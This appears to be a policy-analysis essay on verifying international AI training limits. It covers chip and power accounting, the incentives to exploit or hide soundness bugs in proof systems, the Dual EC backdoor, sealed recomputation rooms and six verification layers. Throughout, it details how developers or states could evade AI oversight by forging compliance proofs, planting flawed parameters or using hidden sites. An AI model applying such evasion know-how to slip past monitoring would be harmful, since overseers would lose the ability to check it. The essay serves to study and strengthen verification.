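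$$\text{operations performed} \le \text{chips} \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{time}$$

Suppose inspectors have counted 1,000 chips at a site, each capable of at most 10^15 operations per second. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the site can perform at most 8.64 × 10^24 operations. If the treaty limit is 10^25 operations, no 100-day run at the site can exceed it, even if the developer submits false proofs, so the inspectors would not need the proofs for this claim.

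With 10,000 chips the maximum is 8.64 × 10^25 operations, and the count is much less conclusive. Suppose the developer declares runs totaling 4 × 10^25. The rest of the capacity may have gone unused, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and rarely run at full speed. It may also have gone into a hidden run several times over the limit. Lost wallets create the same kind of uncertainty in Orchard, but the missing amount there is probably a small part of the total, while here it is more than half.

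Compute also differs from money in that nobody can store it. Forging coins in Orchard leaves a shortfall that can surface years later, when an honest user tries to withdraw money from the pool. A hidden training run leaves no such shortfall, because unused chip time would have been lost anyway and the chips are just as available afterwards. Evidence of the run has to come from records that someone made at the time.

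Electricity is a better candidate in one respect, because energy is conserved and a meter at the edge of a site can measure it. If the meter shows very low power use, the site can't have done much computing. High consumption is harder to interpret, since the work per unit of energy depends on the type of chip and the precision of the arithmetic, and a permitted job may draw as much power as a forbidden one. The network tap in the training design comes closer to a turnstile, because its check for extra training steps works even when the proofs are forged.

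Each of these counts also needs a complete boundary. Every Zcash node has the full record of what entered Orchard, but inspectors must find the chips before counting them. A physical count can still put an upper bound on what a state could have done at the places it covers, provided the state can't tamper with the instruments.

Model behaviour has no total to check against. If a developer forges a proof that an approved model wrote a certain reply, no other reply has to change and no balance comes out wrong. A thousand refusals of dangerous requests are some evidence about the next answer, but they don't limit it in the way that 100 deposited coins limit withdrawals. An auditor could compare the number of a company's replies with the number of its proofs, which would catch replies without a proof but miss those with a forged one.

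Physical measurements might sometimes expose a swapped model. A much smaller substitute would normally need less computing for each reply, which could show up in the timing or power use. But these measurements would be of little use against a developer who made the approved model more dangerous with a little extra training. The two versions would have the same architecture and number of weights, so they would need about the same chips, time and power for replies of the same length.

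## Who would search for bugs, and who would keep them secret

A forged proof is valuable only to a prover that wants to break the rules and thinks it won't be caught. Even a perfect forgery does not remove other evidence, such as chip counts, electricity meter readings and informants' reports, so a soundness bug is less valuable when that evidence is likely to expose the violation.

### What a bug is worth

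Let G be what a prover gains from a violation that nobody detects, L what it loses if someone does, and d the chance of detection. A prover that complies gains and loses nothing. One that violates can expect

$$(1-d)\,G - d\,L$$

Complying is the better choice when this is negative, which happens when

$$d > \frac{G}{G+L}$$

If the loss from getting caught is four times the gain from the violation (G = 1, L = 4), the threshold is 20 percent.

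The formula assumes that a violator forfeits its gain if caught. But a state that had trained a forbidden model might keep a copy whatever the inspectors found. It would then have G either way, so the chance of detection would have to exceed G/L, which is 25 percent here, to deter it. If G were larger than L, even certain detection would not be enough.

A prover without a bug has to get past both the proofs and all the other evidence. Suppose the auditor's samples would catch a violation 90 percent of the time, and everything else would independently catch it 10 percent of the time. Suppose also that an undetected violation gains the prover 1, a detected one loses it 4, and complying is worth 0. The chance of escaping both checks is 0.1 × 0.9, or 9 percent, so the prover complies. With a bug, the prover has to get past only the other evidence, and the chance of detection falls from 91 percent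 to 10 percent. The violation then has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5, so the bug is worth 0.5 to the prover.

If d′ is the chance of detection by means other than proofs, the value of a bug that defeats the proofs completely is

$$V = G - d'\,(G+L)$$

or zero if that comes out negative.

| Chance of detection by other means | Value of the bug (G = 1, L = 4) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 5% | 0.75 |
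| 10% | 0.5 |
| 15% | 0.25 |
| 20% or more | 0 |

A verifier can therefore make a bug worthless without knowing that it exists, by making it likely enough that other methods will catch the cheating. But the prover acts on its own estimate of that chance, d′. An overconfident prover might estimate 5 percent when the true chance is 30 percent, and use the bug.

### Fines for developers, rivalry for states

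The law sets part of L for a developer. The EU AI Act allows the European Commission to fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for offences that include giving the Commission misleading information. A developer with a turnover of €50 billion would face a fine of at most €1.5 billion.

If hiding the true size of a training run is worth €500 million to this developer and the fine is all it stands to lose, the threshold is 0.5/(0.5 + 1.5), or 25 percent. If the violation is worth €5 billion, perhaps because it brings a model to market well before a competitor's, the threshold rises to 77 percent. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation, which would make almost no difference in either case.

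Besides any fine, a provider could lose customers and staff, and the Commission can order it to withdraw a model from the European market. But a regulator may well impose less than the maximum fine.

A state has no regulator above it, so what it loses depends mostly on how the other side reacts, for example by leaving the agreement and training larger models of its own. An analysis in War on the Rocks, a magazine on security policy, considers a US–China agreement to declare all training runs above a certain size. Both sides would have reason to want it if neither expected a small lead to last and if an emergency race would harm them more than concealment could help them. But if a large lead brought a lasting, decisive advantage, the leading state would have little reason to accept any monitoring.

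In that second case, G is very large, and L may also shrink, because a state that has already won can worry less about how its rival responds. With G = 20 and L = 1, the threshold is 95 percent. Few inspection systems could reliably meet that threshold, even with sound proofs.

Governments also disagree about how much detection is enough. In 1963, as War on the Rocks recounts, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and each side's number reflected a political judgement about how much doubt to accept. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

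### Searching with AI

A prover that values a bug at billions could afford a large team of cryptographers. In 2026 it could also use AI systems that had already found soundness bugs. Hornby's discovery of the Orchard flaw was the most prominent case, but AI systems had also found bugs in zkVMs.

*AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) reports that the security firm zkSecurity's AI auditor, zkao, found a critical flaw while scanning OpenVM. The flaw was in a library for *pairing checks*, equations between points on elliptic curves that many signature and proof schemes use. The library accepted a helper value from the prover without checking it fully, so a malicious prover could make any such equation appear to hold. The bug was outside OpenVM's proof system and endangered only programs that used the library. zkao also wrote a small working demonstration, which people at the firm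 confirmed. The firm had first scanned OpenVM four months earlier and had scanned it again as soon as newer models came out. *AI meets Cryptography 1* (2026) reports that the same experiments found seven bugs in an experimental cryptography library from the internet company Cloudflare.

AI can also build tools for human auditors. *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) describes how Trail of Bits prepared to audit Miden, a new zkVM with its own programming language and hardly any tools for examining it. The firm's AI agents spent six months building a decompiler, an automatic code analyser and a formal model of the machine. These tools exposed a missing check on an input from the prover, which would have let a malicious prover forge signatures and take other people's money. An unchecked hint in the AI training design would be the same kind of mistake. The project also produced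 95 machine-checked proofs that parts of Miden's core library were correct.

The largest bug counts come from ordinary software. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. By May, Anthropic and its partners had counted more than 10,000 of high or critical severity, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws*. These are the company's own counts, and success at finding bugs in browsers may not carry over to circuits. Still, these findings and the bugs in Orchard, OpenVM and Miden make it hard to argue that only a handful of experts could find a soundness bug in a treaty's software.

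Software developers repaired vulnerabilities more slowly than the model found them. When Anthropic published its technical account, over 99 percent of the vulnerabilities were still unpatched, so it followed normal practice and withheld the details. This practice means that an AI developer can legitimately hold a long list of unrepaired flaws in other people's software. If the list included a flaw in the software that checks the developer's own compliance, the auditor would depend on the developer to report it.

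A developer also has its newest model before anyone else. Suppose it finishes a model on 1 January and releases it on 1 July. In January the model finds a soundness bug that all earlier models missed. The developer carries out a forbidden training run from February to April, and its forged proofs pass verification. In July the auditor runs the released model on the same verifier software, finds the same bug and has it repaired, three months after the run ended.

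Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners before any general release. Help Net Security names technology companies, a bank and the Linux Foundation among them. An inspectorate could ask for early access too. This has a loose precedent, since Wilcox and colleagues write that Hornby used tools available only to defensive security researchers.

A foreign inspectorate might find it harder to get access to the most advanced AI models. Bloomberg's *Crypto Token's 50% Wipeout Shows Magnitude of AI-Hacking Threat* reported in June 2026 that the US government had ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from its most advanced models, and that the company had shut down access to them. Under a treaty, such an order would leave one side's experts with weaker models for finding bugs in the shared software. Eli Ben-Sasson, a cryptographer who helped create Zcash, predicts in the same article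 that in some cases "the bad guys will find the bugs first".

### Planting a weakness

A party that helps to write the software, or the standard behind it, may not need to search for bugs. The US National Security Agency (NSA) designed the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC), which became both a US and an international standard. In *NIZKs with an Untrusted CRS*, Bellare, Fuchsbauer and Scafuro (2016) give its history as the reason for their research into proofs.

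Dual EC uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. At each step it multiplies a secret number k by Q to get its output, and by P to get the next secret number. Whoever chose the points could have picked a number e, set P = eQ and kept e private. In that case

$$kP = k(eQ) = e(kQ)$$

so multiplying the visible output by e gives the next secret number, and from there all later outputs. With ordinary numbers in place of points, take Q = 7 and e = 3, which makes P = 21. If k = 5, the output is 35 and the next secret number is 105, which is 3 × 35. Here anyone could find e by dividing 21 by 7, but on an elliptic curve nobody knows a feasible way to do the equivalent. The real generator also drops some digits of its output, which an attacker has to guess.

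Two researchers pointed out this possibility in 2007. The NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way". Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that Dual EC was part of an NSA effort to subvert standards, and Reuters reported that the agency had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual EC the default in one of its products. In 2014, other researchers showed that the back door could break TLS, the encryption that protects web traffic.

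A generator like this could defeat an AI audit even if the proofs had no flaws. In the training design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, a secret random seed determines which steps the auditor checks. If the seed came from a generator with a back door, a developer who had seen some of the generator's earlier output could work out the seed in advance and falsify only steps that the auditor would not check.

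Governments have also tampered with equipment. The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF reported in 2020 that in 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines. The company sold weakened machines to governments around the world for decades, and its owners read those governments' messages. The customers had chosen a supplier from a neutral country, much as treaty partners might look for neutral developers to write their verifier software.

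Some proof systems rely on public parameters, a string of numbers that both the prover and the verifier use. Bellare and colleagues examine the case in which an adversary tampers with these parameters. They call a system *subversion sound* if even the party that made the parameters cannot get a false claim accepted. They prove that no system of this type can be both subversion sound and zero knowledge, except for claims so easy that the verifier could check them without a proof.

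Somebody without the witness must be able to imitate a zero-knowledge proof. In these systems, the imitator creates the parameters along with a secret *trapdoor* that lets it write proofs without a witness. If the verifier software always rejected the imitator's proofs of false claims, anyone could tell true claims from false ones by running the imitator and checking whether its proof passed, and the verifier would not need a prover. So for any kind of claim that does need a prover, some imitation proofs of false claims must pass. A cheating prover can run the imitator, publish the parameters, which look just like honest ones, and keep the trapdoor.

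Other combinations are possible. Bellare and colleagues construct a system that protects the prover's secrets no matter who chose the parameters, and is sound as long as the prover did not choose them. This would suit an audit in which the auditor makes the parameters, since the auditor has no reason to weaken its own check. Under a treaty, each side could make the parameters for the proofs it receives. They also describe a subversion-sound system with a weaker secrecy guarantee, which is that the verifier cannot tell which of several valid witnesses the prover used. This guarantee gives a developer little protection if only one set of weights fits its published commitment.

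Another common suggestion is to have a group generate the parameters jointly. Bellare and colleagues doubt this approach because the Snowden documents indicate that companies cooperated with the NSA, willingly or under court orders. Proof systems built on hash functions avoid the problem because their parameters contain no secret for anyone to keep.

No choice of parameters protects against planted code. The Orchard flaw came down to two lines, which would have looked the same if someone had written them on purpose. The training design's new floating-point circuit would give a disloyal programmer many places to leave out a constraint. The drawback for whoever plants such a gap is that anyone who finds it can use it, including the rival state, whereas the Dual EC back door worked only for someone who knew e.

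### How long secret bugs last

Most of what researchers know about how long secret bugs last concerns ordinary software and predates the current AI tools. Ablon's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 study for the research organisation RAND, analysed 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. An exploit is a working method of attack, and a *zero-day* is a flaw the software's makers do not know about. The exploits came from a private research group that Ablon calls BUSBY and describes as a proxy for a nation-state.

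The average zero-day in this collection stayed secret for 6.9 years. A quarter became public within about a year and a half, and another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years. At a constant rate of discovery, that average would mean that 56 percent stay secret for at least four years, which is how long Orchard used its faulty circuit.

Ablon also measured how often someone else found and published a flaw that BUSBY was keeping secret. This happened to 0.87 percent of the flaws in a typical 90-day period, 5.7 percent in a year and 40 percent over the whole 14 years. If soundness bugs were found and published at the same rate, a developer that forged proofs for a three-month training run would face less than a 1 percent chance that its bug became public before the run ended.

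*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found higher numbers in public records. Of more than 2,600 vulnerabilities, 12.7 percent had at least two independent discoverers. The share was 10.8 percent for Chrome, 14 percent for Firefox and 21.9 percent for Android. The first version of the study reported higher rates for both browsers, partly because it counted automatically generated duplicates, which the revised version excluded.

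Herr and colleagues counted flaws that people reported to the software's makers, so easily found flaws probably make up more of their sample than of BUSBY's. BUSBY's flaws were good enough for a skilled group to keep for use. Neither figure gives the chance that a second intelligence service secretly holds the same flaw, which Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* identifies as the main worry of people who oppose government secrecy. As limited evidence on this, Herr and colleagues note that one of five serious NSA vulnerabilities leaked by a group called the Shadow Brokers was already known from attacks by someone else. That would be 20 percent, but nobody knows how typical those five were.

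AI has probably shortened these lifetimes, though there are no comparable measurements yet. Orchard's flaw lasted only one day after the release of Opus 4.8. If many people run the same few models on the same code, they should tend to find the same bugs, which would raise the rate of rediscovery. But a bug that only an unreleased model can find will probably stay secret until other people have an equally good model.

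A bug is less valuable if it will stay secret for less time, but its owner may use it sooner. A state that expects the secret to last seven years can keep the bug for an emergency. If it expects only eight months, it has to decide now whether to start a forbidden training run.

### Disclose or keep

Under a reciprocal treaty, a state that finds a bug in the shared software has to consider that the other side may have it as well. Let V be the value of its own option to cheat, as calculated above, r the chance that the rival holds the bug and would use it, and H the harm if it does. By disclosing, the finder gives up V and removes a risk worth rH. It gains from disclosure when

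$$r\,H > V$$

With V = 0.5 and H = 2, the finder should disclose if r is above 25 percent. If other means of detection improve from 10 to 15 percent, V drops to 0.25 and the threshold halves to 12.5 percent. But better detection would also make the rival less likely to use the bug, which lowers r and weakens the finder's reason to disclose.

Ablon's figure of 5.7 percent a year would favour keeping the bug secret in both cases, but it is a poor guide to r because the rival's cryptographers would be studying this particular software and would have a strong motive to find a bug. How the finder discovered the bug is a better guide. If a publicly available model found it in an afternoon, the rival has probably found it too. A state that needed a secret model to find it would have more reason to think the rival hasn't.

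A state that has already used the bug has something else to lose. Disclosure would invite questions about its own old proofs.

Moore, Friedman and Procaccia, in *Would a ‘Cyber Warrior’ Protect Us?* (2010), modelled a similar choice for ordinary software. Two states may each discover the same flaw. A state that discovers it either tells the software's maker, who repairs it for everyone, or stockpiles it. If only one state holds the flaw, that state gains 1 and the other loses 1. If both stockpile it, these amounts cancel out. Whenever the flaw goes unrepaired, each state also loses an amount δ, between 0 and 1, because criminals can use the flaw too. Neither state knows whether it discovered the flaw first.

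Mutual disclosure is stable in this model only when δ = 1. If one state always discloses, the other can safely stockpile any flaws it finds. At worst, the first state discovers the same flaw and has it repaired, which leaves the stockpiler no worse off than if it had disclosed.

Mutual stockpiling can be stable. In a second version of the model, r is the chance that the other state rediscovers a flaw. For two equally skilled states, the payoffs that Moore and colleagues use make stockpiling stable for both as long as

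$$\delta \le \frac{1-r}{1+r}$$

| Chance of rediscovery | Highest cost δ at which both still stockpile |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.82 |
| 50% | 0.33 |
| 90% | 0.05 |

Moore and colleagues considered a rate near 10 percent realistic for Windows. At that rate, both states would stockpile even if the harm to each from the unrepaired flaw equaled four-fifths of the value of sole possession. If AI tools pushed the rate to 90 percent, even a small harm would lead at least one of them to disclose.

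For a treaty, the size of δ would depend on where the bug is and how much each state values the treaty's limit. Criminals could use a flaw in a zkVM that also protects blockchains, so keeping it secret would put both countries' citizens at risk. A flaw in the compute counter would be useless to criminals because the counter protects no money. If crime were the only harm, δ for that flaw would be close to zero and both states would stockpile such flaws. But if both states cheat, each also loses the restraint it wanted from the other, so a state that values the limit highly has a large δ even when criminals can't use the bug.

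The model has only two states, attacks always succeed, and it leaves out most of what happens after the first decision, including retaliation. Treaty partners would deal with each other for years, and a state that disclosed one bug could wait to see whether its partner disclosed the next. This might lead to more disclosure than the model predicts. Moore and colleagues also find that when the two states differ greatly in skill, the weaker one is more likely to disclose, but they add that this may matter little in practice because the weaker state seldom finds anything.

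The United States has a formal procedure for such decisions, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which government agencies decide together whether to tell a software maker about a flaw. According to Herr and colleagues, an important factor is the chance that someone else will discover the flaw and use it against American citizens. A forged compliance proof would not damage any citizen's computer, so an agency that judged soundness bugs by the usual standard could underrate them. The officials who check the rival's proofs would need a say in the decision.

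For an auditor, V = 0, so it does better to disclose a bug whenever r is above zero. A developer that finds a bug in the auditor's software is in much the same position as a state, because its competitors submit proofs under the same rules and may also know of the bug.

### Can bounties compete?

An independent researcher who finds a soundness bug could report it for a reward or sell it. Herr and colleagues write that malicious buyers are almost always willing to pay more than the software's maker, sometimes far more. Cybernews' *Massive zero-day* (2026) reports that a researcher found a way to break out of KVM, the software that separates customers' virtual machines in much of the cloud. The hosting company Vercel paid him $50,000, the most its programme allowed. An engineer said the same flaw would sell for $1 million underground. That figure comes only from a social media comment, but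 Google had paid another researcher $250,000 for a similar flaw.

States can afford far more than that. RAND estimated that a programme to keep at least five cyber weapons working would cost $125 million to $375 million over five years, or $5 million to $15 million per weapon per year. In the earlier example, a bug was worth half of what the violator would gain. If that gain were $100 million, the bug would be worth $50 million, a thousand times the $50,000 bounty paid for one of the RISC Zero bugs.

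Much larger rewards exist elsewhere. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes a US programme that pays people who report securities fraud 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties. In one case, three whistleblowers received $83 million. A treaty body could base its bounties on what the proofs protect and split the cost between the parties. Vercel's chief technology officer has suggested a common fund for flaws that put the whole industry at risk.

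A bounty can be useful even if it never outbids a state. A bug that a state has kept secret loses its value to that state as soon as someone else reports it, and many researchers would not sell to a foreign intelligence service at any price. If ten independent teams each had a 5 percent chance per year of finding a given bug, the chance that at least one would find it in a year would be about 40 percent (1 − 0.95^10). With twenty teams, it would be 64 percent. These chances would be lower if the teams all used the same AI model.

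Very large bounties could also tempt a programmer to plant a bug and have a friend collect the reward. Whoever runs the bounty programme learns about each bug first. If only one treaty partner's government received the reports, it could hoard the bugs, so both sides would have to receive every report at the same time.

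## How a verifier could learn of a bug or of its use

A verifier can find out whether its software contains a soundness bug by examining the code. To find out whether the prover has used the bug, it needs *independent evidence*, which is information about the prover's conduct that would be just as reliable if the proof system were unsound.

The Orchard bug is now public knowledge, but nobody knows whether anyone used it. Conversely, if inspectors establish that a declared training run used twice the compute stated in its accepted proofs, something in the trusted base has failed. They may still not know whether the developer exploited a soundness bug, used a stolen signing key or had an accomplice tamper with the network tap.

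Each kind of evidence changes how much the other is worth. In the earlier example, a developer had a 20 percent chance of breaking the limit, the software had a 10 percent chance of containing a bug that would hide the violation, and a violator had a 50 percent chance of finding that bug. Now add a channel outside the proofs that catches 20 percent of violations and raises a false alarm about 1 percent of compliant developers. For a developer whose proofs have all passed, the chance of a violation is:

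| Search for bugs | Before consulting the channel | Channel silent | Channel raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has searched | 1.2% | 1.0% | 20% |
| An audit that catches half of all bugs found none | 0.7% | 0.5% | 12% |
| An audit found the bug | 11% | 9% | 71% |

After an alarm, the developer is probably innocent if nobody has found a bug, but probably guilty if somebody has. The absence of an alarm barely changes the probability of guilt in any row, because this channel misses four out of five violations.

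### Searching for the bug

The verifier can audit the circuits, the checking program and the verifier software. In the training design the checker is public, so an audit reveals hardly anything the prover needs to keep secret. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, divides securing verification equipment into four tasks. The verifier must obtain the design, confirm that the system in use matches it, test it for vulnerabilities, and repair or replace whatever fails.

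An audit of the checker's source code doesn't help if the inspectorate runs a program compiled from different code, and confirming that the two match is easy to neglect. Malware on the inspectorate's computer could also report a proof as accepted without checking it. But the verifier chooses that computer, and Baker and colleagues suggest running the same calculation on devices from different suppliers to expose a back door in one of them.

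They also favour small systems. People have found more than 1,000 security vulnerabilities in Linux in recent years alone, despite decades of scrutiny. A program that only keeps virtual machines apart can have tens of thousands of lines of code instead of millions, which makes a thorough audit realistic.

AI models have found bugs in Orchard and OpenVM, so an inspectorate has good reason to search for bugs again whenever a stronger model comes out. A prover can't stop the inspectorate from searching public code, but a developer with an unreleased model can still search it first.

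Public review lets more people search for bugs. One expert told Baker and colleagues about a hardware security laboratory that does 90 percent of its test attacks on open-source systems because they are much easier to study. Openness also helps a prover look for ways to cheat, so Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some details of a verification system and keeping others confidential. A proof system can't gain much from this compromise, because the prover needs every equation to make a proof. It is more useful to keep secret how the verifier chooses records to sample and how it analyzes independent evidence.

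They also propose that intelligence agencies attack verification systems before states adopt them. These agencies have the right skills, but an agency whose government will later submit proofs may prefer to keep its best finding secret. If both sides' agencies report finding nothing, the verifier learns less than it would from the same report by equally skilled independent teams.

Insiders could report a bug that the prover's own experts have found. One academic told Baker and colleagues that he or she estimated the United States has 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students, and perhaps a handful of groups that are very good at attacks. Baker and colleagues think a verifier could identify most of the leading researchers and give them a chance to speak up. The prover would give up little secrecy if the researchers discussed only the shared software.

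But very few people need to know about a soundness bug. Hornby found the Orchard flaw working alone with an AI model. A state could have one trusted cryptographer search for bugs and never tell the engineers who train its models about any it finds. Insiders are more likely to notice the violation than the bug, because the violation involves many more people.

### Recomputing work in a sealed room

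A secure facility could check what the prover's machines did without using a proof at all. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, by Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes such a facility for an agreement between rival states. It is a working draft that invites experts to find its mistakes, and nobody has built the whole system. It would work like this:

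1. **Recording.** Network taps sit on the links between a group of AI machines and the outside world. They hash all the traffic in batches of packets. The taps run no software and do not interpret the contents, which leaves little for an attacker to exploit.
2. **Committing.** The taps send out signed hashes over an optical fibre, which a glass splitter divides so that both parties receive the same signal. The prover recalculates the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the taps are not sending out anything else.
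3. **Storing.** The prover keeps the underlying data, or keeps the means to reproduce it exactly. It also writes a list of which hashes belong to which job.
4. **Challenging.** At any later time, the verifier picks hashes at random and sends its choice over a one-way link into a sealed evaluation room in the prover's data centre.
5. **Opening.** The prover feeds the matching data into the room. At least three small computer clusters receive identical copies and check them against the hashes. The prover trusts one cluster, the verifier another and a third party the last.
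6. **Recomputing.** Each cluster runs the claimed work again and compares the result with the record. It then checks the work against the treaty's rules, for example whether the model was an approved one.
7. **Releasing.** The clusters compare their verdicts, and a verdict leaves the room only if they agree. If nothing is wrong, the verifier may receive no more than the list of hashes it challenged.

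Recomputation can reveal whether a developer used a bug. Suppose the verifier challenges the step that used 10 units of compute but that the circuit let the developer declare as 1. The clusters run the step and count 10 units. The developer can't substitute the data of a smaller step, because the taps hashed the real traffic when it passed. The discrepancy would also show that the accepted proof was false, though it would not identify the missing equation.

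Cankaya distinguishes three kinds of failure. If data are missing or do not match their hash, the prover has failed the challenge outright. If the data match but the recomputed result differs, the cause may be a false claim, a wrongly recorded setting or a technical fault. If the clusters produce different results, there is no verdict, and the discrepancy should be investigated.

A prover might try to use this last rule to block a result it fears, by making its own cluster disagree whenever a challenge hit a forbidden job and then blaming a malfunction. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on how many faults they will tolerate, and on investigative steps that end in a finding of either error or malice. The draft does not specify those steps.

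The clusters also have to be secure. Researchers have hidden back doors in chips by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Cankaya quotes a review of nuclear arms control research that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system". The plan therefore doesn't require both sides to trust any one processor. Where a cluster needs fast AI chips that its owner can't fully trust, a simple trusted device gives them the inputs but withholds the prover's claimed result, so that a compromised chip can't just return the expected answer.

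Three thousand random checks without a failure would give 95 percent confidence that at most 0.1 percent of the records are false, however large the data centre is. These checks, like the samples in the training design, are only as reliable as the system that performs them, but here that system does not include the proof software.

A capable prover can bypass the room. It can run forbidden work at a site without taps, or try to send data past the taps by radio, sound or signals in the power lines. Cankaya thinks it more realistic to keep such leaks below a thousand bits per second than to eliminate them. That limit would hamper a secret job that has to exchange a lot of data, but might still allow one that produces only short answers.

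Training is harder to monitor than inference. The taps normally record traffic between a group of machines and the outside, which includes the questions sent to a model and its answers. During training, most of the revealing traffic stays inside the cluster. The taps would have to surround the whole cluster or record its much faster internal links, and Cankaya expects to need random sampling for the internal links. The design is therefore least developed for checking claims about training, which are the claims someone forging compute proofs would want to falsify.

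In this plan, zero-knowledge proofs could later replace the room. The prover would prove facts about the challenged records without any verifier-controlled device having to handle the prover's secret data. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a single pass over 2,048 tokens for a model with 13 billion weights. FlashProve is now far faster, so the replacement is closer for inference than that figure suggests. But a verifier that then closed the room would lose a way to notice forged proofs.

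### Accounting for power and chips

Inspectors who know a site's chips can compare the work it could have done with the work its owner declared. This comparison could show that a bug had been used, but it reveals nothing about the code. Baker and colleagues explain that the difficult part is estimating *utilisation*, the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves. Utilisation can range from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the job, the hardware and the programming.

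The site with 10,000 chips from the Orchard discussion could perform at most 8.64 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, and its owner declared 4 × 10^25. At 50 percent utilisation, which is common in training, the chips would have performed 4.3 × 10^25 operations, or 0.3 × 10^25 more than declared. At 60 percent they would have performed 5.2 × 10^25, or 1.2 × 10^25 more than declared. The treaty limit was 10^25, so the excess would be large enough for a forbidden run at 60 percent utilisation but not at 50 percent.

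Power meters can narrow this down, but clock speed and temperature also affect the energy per operation. Meta found that its training speed for Llama 3 varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day. A few ordinary meters can measure a whole data centre. Measuring each chip is more precise but may require redesigned servers.

The result also depends on whether the declared work is real. A developer that understates a training run leaves chip time unexplained, which the meters may reveal. With a general soundness bug, it could fill that gap by proving 1.2 × 10^25 operations of permitted inference that never took place. The declared total would then match the chips' actual total, even though some chips had been training a forbidden model. To prevent this, the verifier has to rerun a sample of the declared work instead of relying on its proofs.

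Rerunning a job doesn't catch every form of cheating. A developer might claim the same job several times, add calculations that it never performed, or choose a job whose results it can predict with little computation. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for duplicates and checking intermediate results as well as final answers. They consider unnecessary calculations the hardest of the three to detect.

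### Inspectors, employees and intelligence services

Inspectors can count machines, trace cables and look for hidden rooms. This may reveal that a site could do more than its owner declared, but not what its chips have already calculated. Visits may expose some of the host's secrets, though in nuclear arms control the host's representatives accompany inspectors throughout. Baker and colleagues class inspections for hidden clusters as a supplement to stronger methods, because a state could put a data centre underwater, disguise it as another kind of building or divide the training among many small sites. Tracking AI chips from the factory to their destruction would make it harder to equip hidden sites.

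Inspectors are also needed to protect the other channels by checking that no cable bypasses a tap and that nobody has opened a meter.

Employees are the people most likely to know about a large violation. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors listed in papers on AI models and found 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. But an engineer may know a model's real size without knowing what the company told the inspectorate. If the company uses a false proof to claim that the model is half its real width, nobody who works on the model has any reason to object unless they see the claim.

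Under this proposal, employees would regularly visit an office that the verifier secures and check the declarations relevant to their own work on a supervised computer. The verifier's staff would not see the declarations. Every visit would be the same length, so the employer couldn't identify a whistleblower by how long they stayed. The prover would lose some internal secrecy, because more of its staff would see what it had declared.

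Interviews can expose a violation when people who don't intend to reveal anything contradict each other. A state can prepare for both channels by confining the violation to a small, loyal group and letting everyone else know only fragments. As AI systems take over more of the engineering, that group could shrink further.

Intelligence services might learn of the bug or its use without the prover's cooperation, and a single intercepted message could reveal both. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national services rather than through its own work. But a service may not be able to show its evidence without exposing a source, and a country without strong intelligence of its own has to decide whether to believe an ally. Good counterintelligence can also prevent services from finding out.

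### Six layers without sound proofs

Baker and colleagues arrange the main methods into six layers. Each layer, if complete, is meant to verify compliance on its own, including the absence of hidden data centres. None depends on zero-knowledge proofs. They instead protect secrets with clusters that both sides guard and with *Confidential Computing*, a chip feature that lets only an agreed program use the parties' encrypted data.

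| Layer | Source of evidence | If every zero-knowledge proof were forgeable |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records that the chips make of their own work | Works if the chips are secure |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips or machines | Works if trusted computers analyse the data |
| Analog sensors | Power use and other physical measurements | Works if the verifier reruns declared work to check it |
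| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who choose to report | Works if staff can see the relevant claims |
| Interviews | Staff who reveal something unintentionally | Works |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted signals and hacking | Works |

All six layers could therefore still work if the proof system failed completely, but the three technical ones are not ready. Security features in chips have a poor record. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's features. Baker and colleagues expect that a prover could circumvent the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. The other three layers need less preparation, but it is unclear how well they would work.

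They also assume an unusually strong opponent. In an ordinary security problem, a customer can trust the chip designer to help catch a dishonest cloud company. Here, a government might direct the designer, the manufacturer, the cloud company and the AI developer to deceive the verifier together. Baker and colleagues found that, as of early 2025, most of the specific problems this creates had received little or no research.

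Cankaya assumes the same kind of opponent but notes that a state that wants to remain in the agreement has to cheat secretly. It can't keep attacking until something works, because one visible failure may be enough to expose it. The state can practise on copies of the equipment first, but it still has to get past every layer each time it cheats.

Adding layers helps only if they cover the route the prover would take. If forging proofs at a declared site carried a 60 percent risk of exposure and building a hidden site carried a 10 percent risk, a prover that cared only about the risk would build the hidden site, and better checks at the declared site would leave the chance of detection at 10 percent.

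### Channels that fail together

If two independent channels each catch 20 percent of violations, together they catch 36 percent, because a violation escapes both with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

Now suppose both channels send their readings to the same analysis program, and there is a 50 percent chance that the prover knows of a flaw in it that makes suspicious readings look normal. The channels catch nothing if the prover knows of the flaw and 36 percent, as before, if it doesn't. The average is 18 percent, less than either channel would catch alone with a sound analysis program.

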